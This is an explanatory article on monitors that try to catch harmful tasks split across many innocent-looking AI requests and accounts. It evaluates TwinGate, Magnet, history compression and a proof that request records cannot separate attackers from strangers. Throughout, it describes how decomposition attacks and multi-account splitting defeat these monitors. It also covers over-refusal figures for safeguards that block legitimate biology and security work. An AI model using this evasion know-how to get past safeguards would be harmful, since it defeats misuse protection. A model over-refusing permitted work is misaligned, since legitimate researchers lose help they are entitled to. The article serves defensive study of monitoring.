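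TwinGate produces two embeddings of each request. The first comes from an off-the-shelf model and shows whether the request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate reuses its earlier decision, so a popular harmless question doesn't set off an alarm just because many people ask it. The second comes from a model that the researchers trained on malicious tasks split into pieces. The training moved pieces of the same task closer together and pushed harmless requests away from them. If a new request lands close enough to any earlier request in this second space, TwinGate blocks it. The first piece of an operation normally gets through because it has no earlier piece to match.

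The researchers used 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 malicious tasks, and kept the test tasks out of the training data. TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the malicious tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, so an attacker would usually have one or two answers by then. Requiring three earlier matches instead of one lowered recall to 51%. The system processed 99% of requests in less than 300 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live use.

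TwinGate's false-positive rate can't be compared directly with Brown and colleagues' 1.47%, because TwinGate's is per request and theirs is per conversation. At 0.2% per request, someone who sent 50 harmless requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the blocks were independent. The harmless requests were also unusually easy, because the researchers had removed any that their source marked as potentially unsafe or that a safety classifier flagged. The removed requests are the kind that a toxicologist or penetration tester might make.

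In an additional test, detection became far worse when a larger off-the-shelf model replaced TwinGate's specially trained one, so ordinary similarity of meaning was not enough to connect the pieces of an operation. TwinGate succeeded because it had learned which requests tend to serve the same harmful task. This is different from learning which requests come from the same person. If two strangers happened to ask for two pieces of such a task, the system could block the second stranger because of the first.

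### How much similarity reveals

How likely it is that similar requests come from the same operation depends on who else is using the service. As with the research on microwave weapons, the strength of the evidence is a ratio. Here it is the chance of this much similarity within one operation divided by the chance of it between unrelated users.

Suppose that 60% of paired requests within an operation are similar enough to share a cluster. If the other users are mostly fixing ordinary software, perhaps one unrelated pair in 1,000 is that similar, so a pair from the same operation is 600 times as likely to share a cluster as an unrelated pair. Among penetration testers who follow the same manuals, three unrelated pairs in ten might be that similar, and the ratio falls to 2. These invented figures illustrate why a monitor can do well in Brown and colleagues' traffic and still be of little help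 in telling intruders from testers, even if the attacks are equally similar to each other in both settings.

A university computer security course would be a hard case for all three designs. Thirty students receive the same exercise on Monday and work on it from separate accounts, so their requests are alike, mention the same practice server and contain the pieces of a complete attack. Even a careful human reviewer who saw only the requests might conclude that one group was behind them.

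In August 2026, Sun and colleagues retested TwinGate and an adapted version of Brown and colleagues' design against matched benign requests, which ask for the same components as an attack. When the researchers limited wrongful blocks to 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, neither system stopped any attacks. After they removed an accidental difference in wording between the attacks and the matched requests, neither system's scores distinguished the two better than chance. The adapted version monitored only requests, while Brown and colleagues' original also monitors agents' actions, so this was not an exact repeat of their experiment. The result is still credible evidence, particularly about TwinGate, because Bowen Sun is also the first author of the TwinGate paper.

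Similarity is more useful for deciding which accounts to investigate than for deciding which requests to refuse. A cluster of thirty accounts working on similar intrusions is worth investigating, and the investigator can check evidence that the text doesn't contain, such as payment details, shared infrastructure or a university email address. If the accounts turn out to belong to a class, the students can carry on with coursework that an automatic refusal would have interrupted. Another way to avoid linking strangers is to combine evidence only within a single account, as Isak and Dressman do, but this misses operations that spread their work across several accounts.

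## Counting the components one account has collected

Magnet, the single-account system that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a checklist for each account. It marks what the AI model has produced for the user, session by session, and never erases a mark.

For each kind of attack, experts list in advance the components it requires, much as MITRE ATT&CK breaks intrusions into techniques. A phishing attack, for example, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for putting a page online. A language model then reads only the assistant's side of each session and decides whether the session produced each component. Its answers form a *binary vector*, with a one or a zero for each component.

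Suppose a list has five components, A to E, and an account has run four sessions.

| Session | A | B | C | D | E | Collected so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| All four, merged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 5 |

Magnet merges the sessions with the logical operation OR, which gives a 1 wherever at least one session has a 1:

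10000 OR 00000 OR 10100 OR 01001 = 11101.

A company that flags accounts once they have collected 80% of the components on any list would flag this one after the fourth session, although no session produced more than two components. The second copy of A doesn't change the count, and neither does the empty second session, which would have lowered an average suspicion score. The four collected components also give a reviewer a reason for the flag.

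The count covers only what this service supplied. The user may have found component D on a website or asked a weaker model for it, as in the combinations of models that Jones and colleagues studied. A user with a count of four out of five may therefore already have all five components.

### The argument for tracking capability

By *capability*, Isak and Dressman mean something a session actually produced that the user can combine with other pieces. Their argument for tracking it, instead of relying on what users say they want, runs roughly as follows:

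1. A user's stated intent is part of the prompt, and users can write whatever they like in a prompt.
2. A monitor that relies on stated intent therefore fails as soon as a user finds one convincing story.
3. Working code and the effects of an agent's actions are much harder to disguise.
4. Nobody can tell whether a harmless-looking component will matter until the pieces that go with it appear, perhaps many sessions later. A monitor that gives each session a harm score and discards the content has to decide too early.
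5. A company should therefore record what each user has obtained, across all sessions, and keep that record separate from any judgment about intent.

There is good evidence that judgments about intent are fragile. The 115 tasks in *OpenSafeIntent* each include an ambiguous request and four rewordings, and models often switched between safe and unsafe answers when only the wording changed. Mistakes can also hurt honest users. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious based only on their text, and the researchers acknowledge that their classifier labels some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

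The fact that users can write anything is a poor reason to ignore what they write. People often lie to look innocent, but hardly anyone falsely claims a guilty purpose. A claim to be a student is therefore weak evidence, while the GTG-17003 user's account of writing restricted briefings largely settled that case. Magnet does not read prompts, so it would miss a description like that unless the assistant's answer repeated it and an expert had put it on a list. Isak and Dressman want companies to add intent as a second signal, which each organization could weigh in its own way, but they tested only the capability signal.

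Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, makes the opposite case, that monitors should look for intent in the prompts before anything has happened. The argument treats an attack as a chain:

goal → prompts → actions → logs.

Each step can lose information about the goal but can't add any. In the notation of information theory, where I(x; y) is the amount by which knowing y reduces uncertainty about x,

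I(goal; prompts) ≥ I(goal; actions) ≥ I(goal; logs).

So the prompts are the best place to look for the goal. The inequality holds as long as the goal affects the agent's actions only through the prompts, but it describes what a perfect reader could learn. It also means that if someone's prompts reveal almost nothing about the goal, the actions reveal no more.

This limits what anyone can conclude from Isak and Dressman's count, but it doesn't refute them, because they aren't trying to measure the user's goal. If two users with different aims tend to write the same prompts, nobody can tell them apart by listing the answers they received.

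"Intent" can also mean the task that a set of requests serves, whoever is asking. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. They trained a small model to search past requests for ones that support the same hidden task as a new request, even if the topics differ, and then had a safety classifier judge the group. In their harmless example, the owner of a robotics project asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. On tasks held out of its training, the small model found related requests better than much larger general-purpose models did, and it led to the highest recall among the trained search models they compared.

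This approach replaces the experts' lists with training examples, which may help with tasks that no expert has broken down. But a hobbyist and an arms manufacturer could both be working on the same robot, so the "intent" that Liao and colleagues describe is closer to one of Magnet's lists than to a person's purpose.

### A security trainer who completes the list

Suppose a hospital's security trainer runs phishing exercises twice a year. The trainer sends staff a fake email, counts how many enter a password on a fake login page, and offers those people a short course. The trainer prepares the exercise with an AI model over several sessions, and by the end the trainer's account has collected every component on the phishing list.

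Magnet's count of five out of five is correct, and the trainer could run a phishing attack that afternoon. But the company would be wrong to conclude that the trainer is an attacker, and Isak and Dressman's phrasing makes that mistake easy. They assume the person is an attacker both in the question they want to replace, whether "this attacker" wants to do something harmful, and in the one they propose, "has this attacker accumulated the components of something harmful?"

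Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the trainer has collected every component on the list. Recognizing components more accurately wouldn't help either, since it would only make Magnet's count more reliable. The trainer differs from a phisher in having the hospital's permission and in whose inboxes the email reaches. A company might see some of this, such as a list of recipients who all work at the trainer's hospital, but Magnet has no place to record these facts because they are not components of phishing.

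The trainer set out to build a phishing exercise, but a web developer could fill the same list by accident, because login forms and code that sends email are everyday work. Suppose each of the developer's sessions has a 1% chance of producing any given component on a five-item list, independently of the others. The chance that the account has at least four of the five is about 0.5% after 20 sessions and 86% after 200. These figures are invented. A good extraction model might also distinguish a company's own login page from a copy of someone else's. But a record that only grows will tend to make long-standing customers look worse, so a company would probably want old marks to expire, which would weaken Magnet's ability to catch a patient attacker.

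### Compressing the history instead

The main alternative to Magnet is *history compression*, in which a monitor keeps a short selection from a user's past and a language model judges the selection as a whole. Brown and colleagues' 2025 monitor did this with up to thirty prompts. Azarafrooz tested a version that keeps up to 50 entries and drops the least surprising ones when the buffer is full.

In the first of two simulated test sets, with 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the selection than with the full log, even though the selection leaves out evidence. It caught 25 attacks from the selection and 23 from the full log. The longest log filled only about 15% of the million tokens that current models can read at once, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference. A few suspicious messages are probably harder to notice among the ordinary ones around them.

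Half of the harmless cases were made to resemble attacks. Some contained a long run of routine approvals followed by another approval request. Others split an instruction between two agents, which looked like secret coordination. The model flagged seven of these 14 cases when given the full log and three when given the selection. It flagged none of the 14 ordinary harmless cases either way. Three in 14 is a false-positive rate of 21%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 48%, and Azarafrooz advises readers to treat all the numbers as directional.

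When the same model read each session separately, it caught all 26 attacks, but it also wrongly flagged nine of the harmless cases that resembled attacks and three of the ordinary ones. Each attack must therefore have contained at least one session that looked bad on its own. This makes the set a better test of whether a monitor can ignore noise than of whether it can connect harmless pieces.

Azarafrooz gave the monitor a written policy for each simulated agent, stating what the agent may and may not do, and defined an attack as a violation of that policy. This would help the security trainer, because a hospital could write a policy that allows the trainer's agent to prepare phishing exercises for hospital staff. A public chatbot has no such document for each of its users, and the company running it can't infer one from their requests.

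Isak and Dressman object that compression requires choosing what to keep before it is clear what will matter. A plain login form may rank below fifty more unusual messages and be dropped, so a phishing email that arrives a month later can't be linked to it. This criticism is fair, but Magnet loses information too. It reduces each session to ones and zeros, so the Moscow buyer's briefing on avoiding trade controls would be lost unless someone had written a checklist for sanctions evasion. Compression would probably have kept the briefing, because it was the most unusual thing in the account. A company could run both, using compression to keep revealing documents and the checklists to keep track of ordinary components.

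### The test on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately, and the other was their own version of compression, which kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. All three used the same language model and expert lists.

The researchers summarize performance with the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

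F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1 score. Isak and Dressman describe the test set as balanced, and the counts in the last two columns are based on an even split, which reproduces every published percentage.

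Combining evidence across sessions clearly helped, since both detectors that did it caught over 45 more attacks than the per-session detector. Magnet's lead over compression is only five attacks and one false alarm, which could easily be chance. The per-session detector also did better than the theory would suggest. It recognized 75 attacks, each from a single session, but it should have caught almost none if all the components had looked harmless alone.

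The harmless cases were either conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, or failed attacks by a simulated attacker. Another model scored each attack's results against a checklist, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if it met at least half the items. "Harmful" in this test therefore means roughly that the user obtained at least half of the required pieces, which is close to what Magnet measures.

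This labeling ignores purpose. A would-be phisher who collected too few components counts as harmless, and by the same standard the hospital's trainer would count as harmful, so flagging the trainer would improve Magnet's score. The 95% precision is evidence that Magnet counts components well, but it doesn't measure how many people with a full list mean harm.

The even split also makes the precision look better than it would be in use. Six false alarms in 168 is a rate of 3.6%. At the same rates, a service with 100,000 accounts, 100 of them belonging to attackers, would flag 75 attackers and about 3,570 other people, for a precision of 2%. Ordinary users might be flagged less often, because the six false alarms could mostly have been failed attacks, but security trainers would be flagged more often.

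Isak and Dressman also tested whether mixing ordinary sessions into an attack would hide it. They write in their introduction that such sessions weaken compression, but all the detectors still worked fairly well in their experiment. Compression did become less reliable than Magnet when an attacker deliberately interfered with the history. The experiment with ordinary sessions started from attacks, so it didn't measure whether a long honest history eventually fills a list.

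The attacks covered only phishing and incendiary devices, two harms whose parts experts can list fairly easily. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can't detect an attack that nobody has broken down in advance. To detect the Nimbus Hub operation before OpenAI published the case, Magnet would have needed an expert to think of a list containing the locations of federal offices, flattering emails and face-swapping software. Many real recruiters would have matched most of that list.

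They also assume that each attacker uses one account. Sun and colleagues point out that monitors with memory have succeeded in tests where they could see the whole history from which someone combines answers, but an attacker can hide part of that history by using several accounts.

### Flagging at the right moment

Magnet's threshold also determines when it flags a user. In the example with five components, a threshold of 80% flags the user only after they have received four. A threshold of 40% would flag them one session earlier, after two components, but it would also flag many more web developers.

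Every monitor that Pramod and colleagues tried on split-up tasks was weak on timing. The researchers started from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset from Chen and colleagues that splits harmful tasks for AI agents into series of three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. Chen and colleagues had used it to test *sequential monitors*, which reread the user's requests after each new one and estimate the probability of a harmful aim. They found that a small, cheap model with a good prompt could beat larger reasoning models at this. But their scoring gave full credit for flagging the first request, even though it might not yet show any sign of harm.

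Pramod and colleagues added an agent's replies and simulated actions to the requests and defined a *harm window* for each transcript. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes with the action that carries out the overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a first flag counts as timely from message 25 to message 68. The median window was only ten messages long.

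They measured how well monitors separated harmful from harmless transcripts with the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for four monitors that ran on the same model and flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

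| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of all the requests so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given everything so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations taken from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

So a monitor could recognize nearly every harmful transcript and still locate the harm incorrectly at least half the time. Even these figures are inflated, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each column after seeing the results. When they set the thresholds beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the share of timely flags fell to 38% for the monitor that used quotations and to 4% for the one that judged intent.

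Most of the action monitor's lead over the intent monitor in the table comes from how timing was scored. The intent monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which counts as too early. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's own messages, the intent monitor's share of timely flags rose from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%.

Almost all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message that the agent had not yet sent. Their labeling rules exclude preparation on the grounds that a draft harms nobody. Two others fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one was a plain mistake. The boundary between preparation and harm is also hard to place. A second AI model labeled 40 of the transcripts and chose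 exactly the same message as the start of the harm in 27.

Whether the 18 flags were errors depends on what the company does next. Blocking someone over a draft is hard to justify, since the hospital's trainer writes the same draft. Asking what the draft is for takes a few minutes of the trainer's time and may stop a phisher before anyone loses a password. Magnet counts components that people collect before they use them, so almost all its flags come at this early stage and make more sense as a reason to ask than to ban.

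Monitors can also flag people who obtained nothing. Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful transcripts and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. The intent monitor still flagged 95% of them, often treating the refusal as a sign of guilt. The monitor that judged actions in context flagged 47%, all before the agent had done anything labeled harmful. A company might reasonably want to know about users who made these requests, but the flags prevent nothing and take reviewers' time away from attacks in progress.

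Waiting for the window to open wouldn't clear the trainer of suspicion either, because the exercise requires the trainer to send a deceptive email to real employees, the same action that opened the window in the 72-message transcript. Each of these transcripts was a single conversation in which the monitor could read every message, and even there the hospital's permission would appear only if someone had mentioned it.

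## A proof of what request records cannot reveal

Suppose that on the same afternoon, one account asks a chatbot for a login form, another asks for an email template, and a third asks how to put a web page online. Together, the answers contain the main parts of a phishing attack.

In one world, a single person opened all three accounts and combined the answers. In another, three strangers sent the requests: a web developer, a manager at a charity and a student building a first website. The wording, order, timing and account details of the requests are the same in both worlds, and so are the answers. The worlds differ only in what happens to the answers after they leave the service, which the company can't see.

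Sun and colleagues proved in August 2026 that no monitor working from these records can distinguish the two worlds. When the first request arrives, the monitor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. The records are therefore still identical when the second request arrives, and by the same reasoning when the third does. (If the monitor makes some decisions at random, the proof uses the same random draws in both worlds.) A monitor that blocks the third request stops a phisher in one world and turns away a student in the other, and the company can't tell from its records which happened.

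More analysis doesn't help, because anything a monitor computes from identical records is also identical. Sun and colleagues extend the proof to embeddings, summaries, classifier scores, the model's internal activity and a monitor that keeps retraining itself on the traffic. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues argued that filtering a model's outputs can't stop people from combining permissible answers into a forbidden one. The newer proof also covers monitors that remember every request from every user. A company could still reduce the harm by making its answers less useful, but the student would get those answers too.

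The proof shows only that two such worlds can exist, not how often real attackers leave records that three strangers could also have left. The company can still use what it already knew about how common attackers are but, as with the research on microwave weapons, studying the same records more closely won't change that estimate.

### The price of stopping an attack

To calculate what it costs to stop attacks under these conditions, Sun and colleagues add several assumptions:

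- The attacker asks for each component once and can't get it anywhere else.
- Ordinary users request the same components, and the company knows which component of each task they request least.
- Nothing the monitor can see distinguishes the attacker's request from the matched benign requests, so each is equally likely to be the attacker's.
- Each request counts toward only one component of one task.

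The second assumption is generous to the company, which would normally have to guess. The third does most of the work. Under these assumptions, the lowest attack success that any monitor can achieve is

attack success = max(0, 1 − B / D).

Attack success is the attacker's chance of completing the task that the monitor protects least well. B is the expected number of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks, and D is the number it must block to stop every task. D is the sum, over all tasks, of the number of requests ordinary users make for the task component they request least.

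Suppose there is one task, and the attacker needs two components to complete it. Four ordinary users also request the first component, and ten request the second. Refusing the first component to everyone stops the attack and turns away only four ordinary users, the fewest possible, so D is 4.

If the company accepts only one wrongful block on average, it can refuse the first component to everyone with a probability of 1/4 and otherwise let all the requests through. The expected number of wrongful blocks is 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the attack succeeds with a probability of

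1 − 1/4 = 75%.

Other policies with the same limit on wrongful blocks do no better. The company could block one of the five requests for the first component at random. The attack would then succeed 80% of the time, with 0.8 expected wrongful blocks, exactly what the formula gives for B = 0.8. Blocking requests for the second component instead would be worse, because with a limit of one expected wrongful block, the company could refuse it to everyone only one time in ten, leaving attack success at 90%.

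If the monitor can't distinguish between the requests for a component, it is as likely to block each matched request as the attacker's. With c matched requests and a blocking probability of r, it wrongly blocks c × r requests on average. This total is lowest when the company chooses the component with the smallest c, and dividing the blocks between components can't reduce it further.

When a company protects several tasks, it should make one random draw for all of them. Suppose it stops each of two tasks half the time. An attacker who needs only one of them succeeds 75% of the time if the company tosses a separate coin for each task, but 50% of the time if a single toss decides both. The expected number of wrongful blocks is the same either way. Companies are unlikely to run their safeguards by coin toss, but the calculation gives a minimum standard for judging real monitors.

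### The cost across 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then built a set of harmful programming tasks in computer security, which they ran only in an isolated test environment. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it as a whole, a smaller model without safeguards couldn't complete it alone, a commercial service answered the request for each component, and the answers worked when the researchers put them together. Of 491 candidates, 262 qualified.

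Language models wrote the matched benign requests, varying the language, setting and type of organization. The researchers kept a request only if the service's answer passed the same tests as the corresponding component of the attack. Each matched request therefore shares a subject with the attacker's request and also produces code that does the same job.

The main test used the 91 tasks for which every component had at least ten matched requests. They had 365 components and 11,393 matched benign requests between them. Adding up the least-requested component of each task gives D = 1,998, so stopping every task meant denying

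1,998 / 11,393 ≈ 17.54%

of the matched requests. Stopping only the cheapest quarter of the tasks would have cost 2.23%. A company that limited itself to denying 1%, or about 114 requests, could reduce attack success only to about 94%.

These percentages depend on how the researchers built the set. They generated between 10 and 53 matched requests for each component, but a real service might receive thousands for one component and none for another. Refusing a component that nobody else wants takes nothing away from other users. Overlap between tasks also helps the company, since one refusal can disrupt several tasks. When the researchers merged components so that tasks shared 80% of them, the loss to other users from stopping every task fell from 17.54% to 13.41%.

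### Ten policies under two limits

The 94% floor assumes that the company knows which component each request is for. Real monitors have to infer this from the text. Sun and colleagues compared ten policies, including no defense, on 21 of the 91 tasks, which they had kept for the final test. They capped wrongful blocks at 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests from real ChatGPT conversations.

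| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests denied | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | No |
| Safety classifier, current request only | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clustering of similar requests | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | Yes |
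| Model that compares requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | No |
| Model that judges a log of components | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Automatic matching to a list of components | 93.9% | 1.42% | No |
| Perfect recognition of components, no linkage | 0% | 22.34% | No |

Besides the option of having no defense, five policies stayed within both limits. Four of them stopped no attacks, and the fifth, which kept a running summary, stopped about 2%.

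The policies that relied on a language model's judgment all used a small model, with two billion parameters, to keep costs down. A stronger model would presumably judge the requests better. When the researchers asked a larger model directly whether a handful of requests completed a harmful task, it had to flag 48% of the harmless sets to catch all the harmful ones.

But better reading could help only to a limited extent. Five of the monitors were already good at distinguishing requests for the protected components from unrelated traffic, with AUC scores of about 0.97 to 0.99. The researchers also tested whether monitors could distinguish the original attack requests from the matched benign ones. After they removed an opening passage that appeared in every matched request and in none of the attacks, all eight monitors scored between 0.49 and 0.54, close to chance.

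The last policy in the table didn't have to interpret the requests, because the researchers told it which component each one was for. It treated everyone's answers as if one person held them, and refused any request that would complete a task. This stopped every attack but denied 22.34% of the matched requests, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 17% for the same set. The extra refusals occur because a monitor must decide on each request before later ones arrive. In the example with two components, if the first person to write gets the component that only four ordinary users want, the monitor must then refuse the other component, which ten want.

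The researchers also had this policy keep a separate list for each account. It then denied no matched requests, but it stopped no attacks when the attacker's accounts were unlinked.

### Why the test needs matched requests

On a second set of tasks, unlike any the monitors had encountered before, the running-summary monitor stopped about 97% of attacks and blocked only 0.075% of unrelated requests, but it also blocked 65% of the matched requests. It appeared to do far better than on the first set because it was recognizing a kind of work and refusing most of the people who did it. A test against ordinary traffic alone would not have revealed this problem.

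A limit on matched requests isn't enough by itself either. TwinGate rarely blocked general traffic in Sun and colleagues' original test, but in the August retest, with settings chosen to meet only the limit on matched requests, it blocked between 43% and 63% of unrelated requests. A company that looked at only one of these populations could choose a monitor that was unusable for the other. Matched requests represent people such as the penetration testers and security students who were missing from the benign traffic in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

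A company could reasonably accept a limit on wrongful blocks higher than 1% for work that might start a pandemic, but raising the limit helped only gradually. Even when the researchers chose the thresholds using the second set of tasks itself, the best monitor let through about 96% of attacks at a 1% limit and 60% at a 10% limit.

### Users the service already knows

The company can do much better if ordinary users keep the same accounts and it can recognize them. Suppose that all four ordinary requests for the first component come from one university laboratory's account, while the attacker uses a new account. The company could block the first request for that component from any account it doesn't know, and allow later requests from the same account. It would wrongly block the laboratory once and let its other three requests through. It would also block the attacker's only request, so attack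 success would fall from 75% to zero with the same single wrongful block as before.

The effect on the 91 tasks is just as large. If the ordinary requests for each component come from one stable account, the company has to make only one wrongful block per task, or 91 of the 11,393 matched requests (0.80%). When every ordinary user is new, it has to block 17.54%, even though the text of the requests is the same. Sun and colleagues also tried hundreds of random arrangements between these extremes. With wrongful blocks limited to 1%, attack success was between 36% and 91% in nine out of ten arrangements, so how often the same users return can matter a great deal.

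These figures are for one attempt per component. Most of the advantage disappears if attackers can try again, unless the company has independent evidence linking the attempts or can make repeated attempts difficult.

Recognizing established users is a kind of linkage, since it connects a user's request to their past activity. It disadvantages newcomers, because a doctoral student who opens an account on the first day of a project looks just like the attacker in this example. An established account doesn't guarantee an honest user either, since an attacker may have stolen access to it, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did.

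### A monitor that knows who combines the answers

Sun and colleagues also describe a hypothetical monitor that has information about which component each request is for and who will combine the answers. It can stop every attack without blocking any ordinary users by letting the attacker collect all but one of the components and refusing the last. The policy that recognized every component but had no information about who was combining them had to deny 22.34% of the matched requests to achieve the same protection. That missing information accounts for the whole difference, and the company can't get it by reading the requests more carefully. It needs other evidence, such as verified identities, payment records or information from other companies.

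Even this ideal monitor would make mistakes on a real service. In the study, it never blocks an ordinary user, because the researchers assumed that no ordinary user collects all the components of a task. The hospital's security trainer collects them all, so the monitor would block the request for the last one.

### Whether attackers look like ordinary users

The least certain assumption is that nothing visible distinguishes an attacker from the ordinary users who request the same components. Sun and colleagues enforced it in their experiment by rotating the attacker's role among the requests for each component, so that each request was the attacker's about equally often. This kept the monitors from exploiting chance differences in wording, but it also means the experiment can't show whether the assumption is true of real attackers.

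There is some evidence that attackers' records often differ from those strangers would leave. The testers who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor reused variants of the same attack across accounts, even though they had access to the monitor's scores. Three strangers would be unlikely to do that, so the two-worlds argument doesn't apply to an attacker who does.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found something similar for a different kind of misuse: collecting a model's answers through many accounts to train a rival model. Khilar added 50 coordinated accounts to real chat traffic and tried to detect them from their requests alone. When the accounts sent questions from a collection of generated math problems, three detectors caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks.

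Neither result applies easily to a task with a few components. Brown and colleagues' testers averaged about 17,000 attempts each, and anyone who makes that many will repeat themselves. Sun and colleagues' tasks have between two and six components, so an attacker who asks for each one once has much less to reuse. Khilar's coordinated accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts compared, and when the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that was both effective and reliable enough to use.

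Coordinated accounts can also be innocent. Khilar simulated legitimate groups of ten accounts that worked through a standard math test, as a customer might when evaluating a model. They set off the same detectors in 87% to 100% of weeks. Khilar also proves a limit for such cases. If an innocent group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share π of weeks, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the attackers in at most a share α/π of weeks. With false alarms in 1% of weeks and a look-alike group in one week out of five, that is

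0.01 / 0.2 = 5%.

A difference between attackers and ordinary users therefore has to be large to be useful. Suppose a monitor is k times as likely to block an attacker's request as a matched benign one. The trade-off becomes

attack success = max(0, 1 − k × B / D).

In the example with two components, a monitor with k = 2 would reduce attack success from 75% to 50% with the same single wrongful block. A monitor would need a k of about 17.5 to stop all 91 tasks while denying only 1% of the matched requests. Sun and colleagues measured k at 1,381 monitor settings on their second set of tasks and found a median of 1.03. The running-summary monitor did better, with a median of about 1.6, but it never stayed within both limits. A distinctive phrase that an attacker repeats across many accounts could produce a much higher k, because ordinary users might never write it, though a handful of plain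 programming questions probably would not.

Anthropic's September report describes real campaigns of both kinds. To collect Claude's reasoning, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba inserted the same prompt into requests from more than 3,500 accounts, which made the requests recognizable as a group. Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Ordinary people had written those requests, so their text may have been indistinguishable from that of requests by Claude's own customers. Anthropic does not specify how it uncovered this campaign, but it finds such networks using signs of irregular activity and account metadata, which can have details in common across one operator's accounts even when the requests do not.

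## What wrongful blocking costs researchers

When a monitor can't distinguish attackers from ordinary users who need the same components, blocking the attackers also blocks some of the ordinary users. The number of ordinary users blocked depends largely on how rare attackers are.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to harmful operations. A monitor with 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 75 of those 100. It also flags

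999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

legitimate users. Its precision is 75 / 10,074, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the monitor would flag only about 100 legitimate users, and its precision would rise to about 43%. That is a demanding standard. Brown and colleagues' cross-session monitor wrongly refused something in at least 1.47% of benign conversations, and none of those conversations came from security researchers.

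A company that tracks only the overall flag rate could also easily miss a heavy burden on a small group. If 5,000 of the million users are security researchers and the monitor flags 20% of them, that is 1,000 researchers, but they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

### What the published figures count

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that check every request. When a classifier fires, a weaker model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a wide "safety margin", in which the classifiers also block probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refuses some requests itself, and a separate monitor can block its answers.

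Both companies have published figures on how often these safeguards intervene, but the figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch: under 5% | Sessions with a fallback | How many fallbacks were mistakes |
| Fable 5 in August: about 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks, compared with before the update | The actual rate before or after |
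| GPT-6 Astra: 2.2% | Benign biology prompts that the model itself refused | Blocks by the separate monitor |
| GPT-6 Astra: 4.7% | Benign prompts refused in an outside biology test, with safeguards on | Everyday use by biologists |

The 5% figure reported by CSO is a share of all sessions, but a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US called it a false-positive rate and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards far more often in testing. The figure and the practitioner's observation could both be accurate. If biologists and security professionals account for fewer than 5% of sessions, Anthropic could block every one of those sessions and still stay under 5%. Outside tests also found that refusals were concentrated in certain fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of tasks in one general test, mostly on science questions,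 while another tester recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

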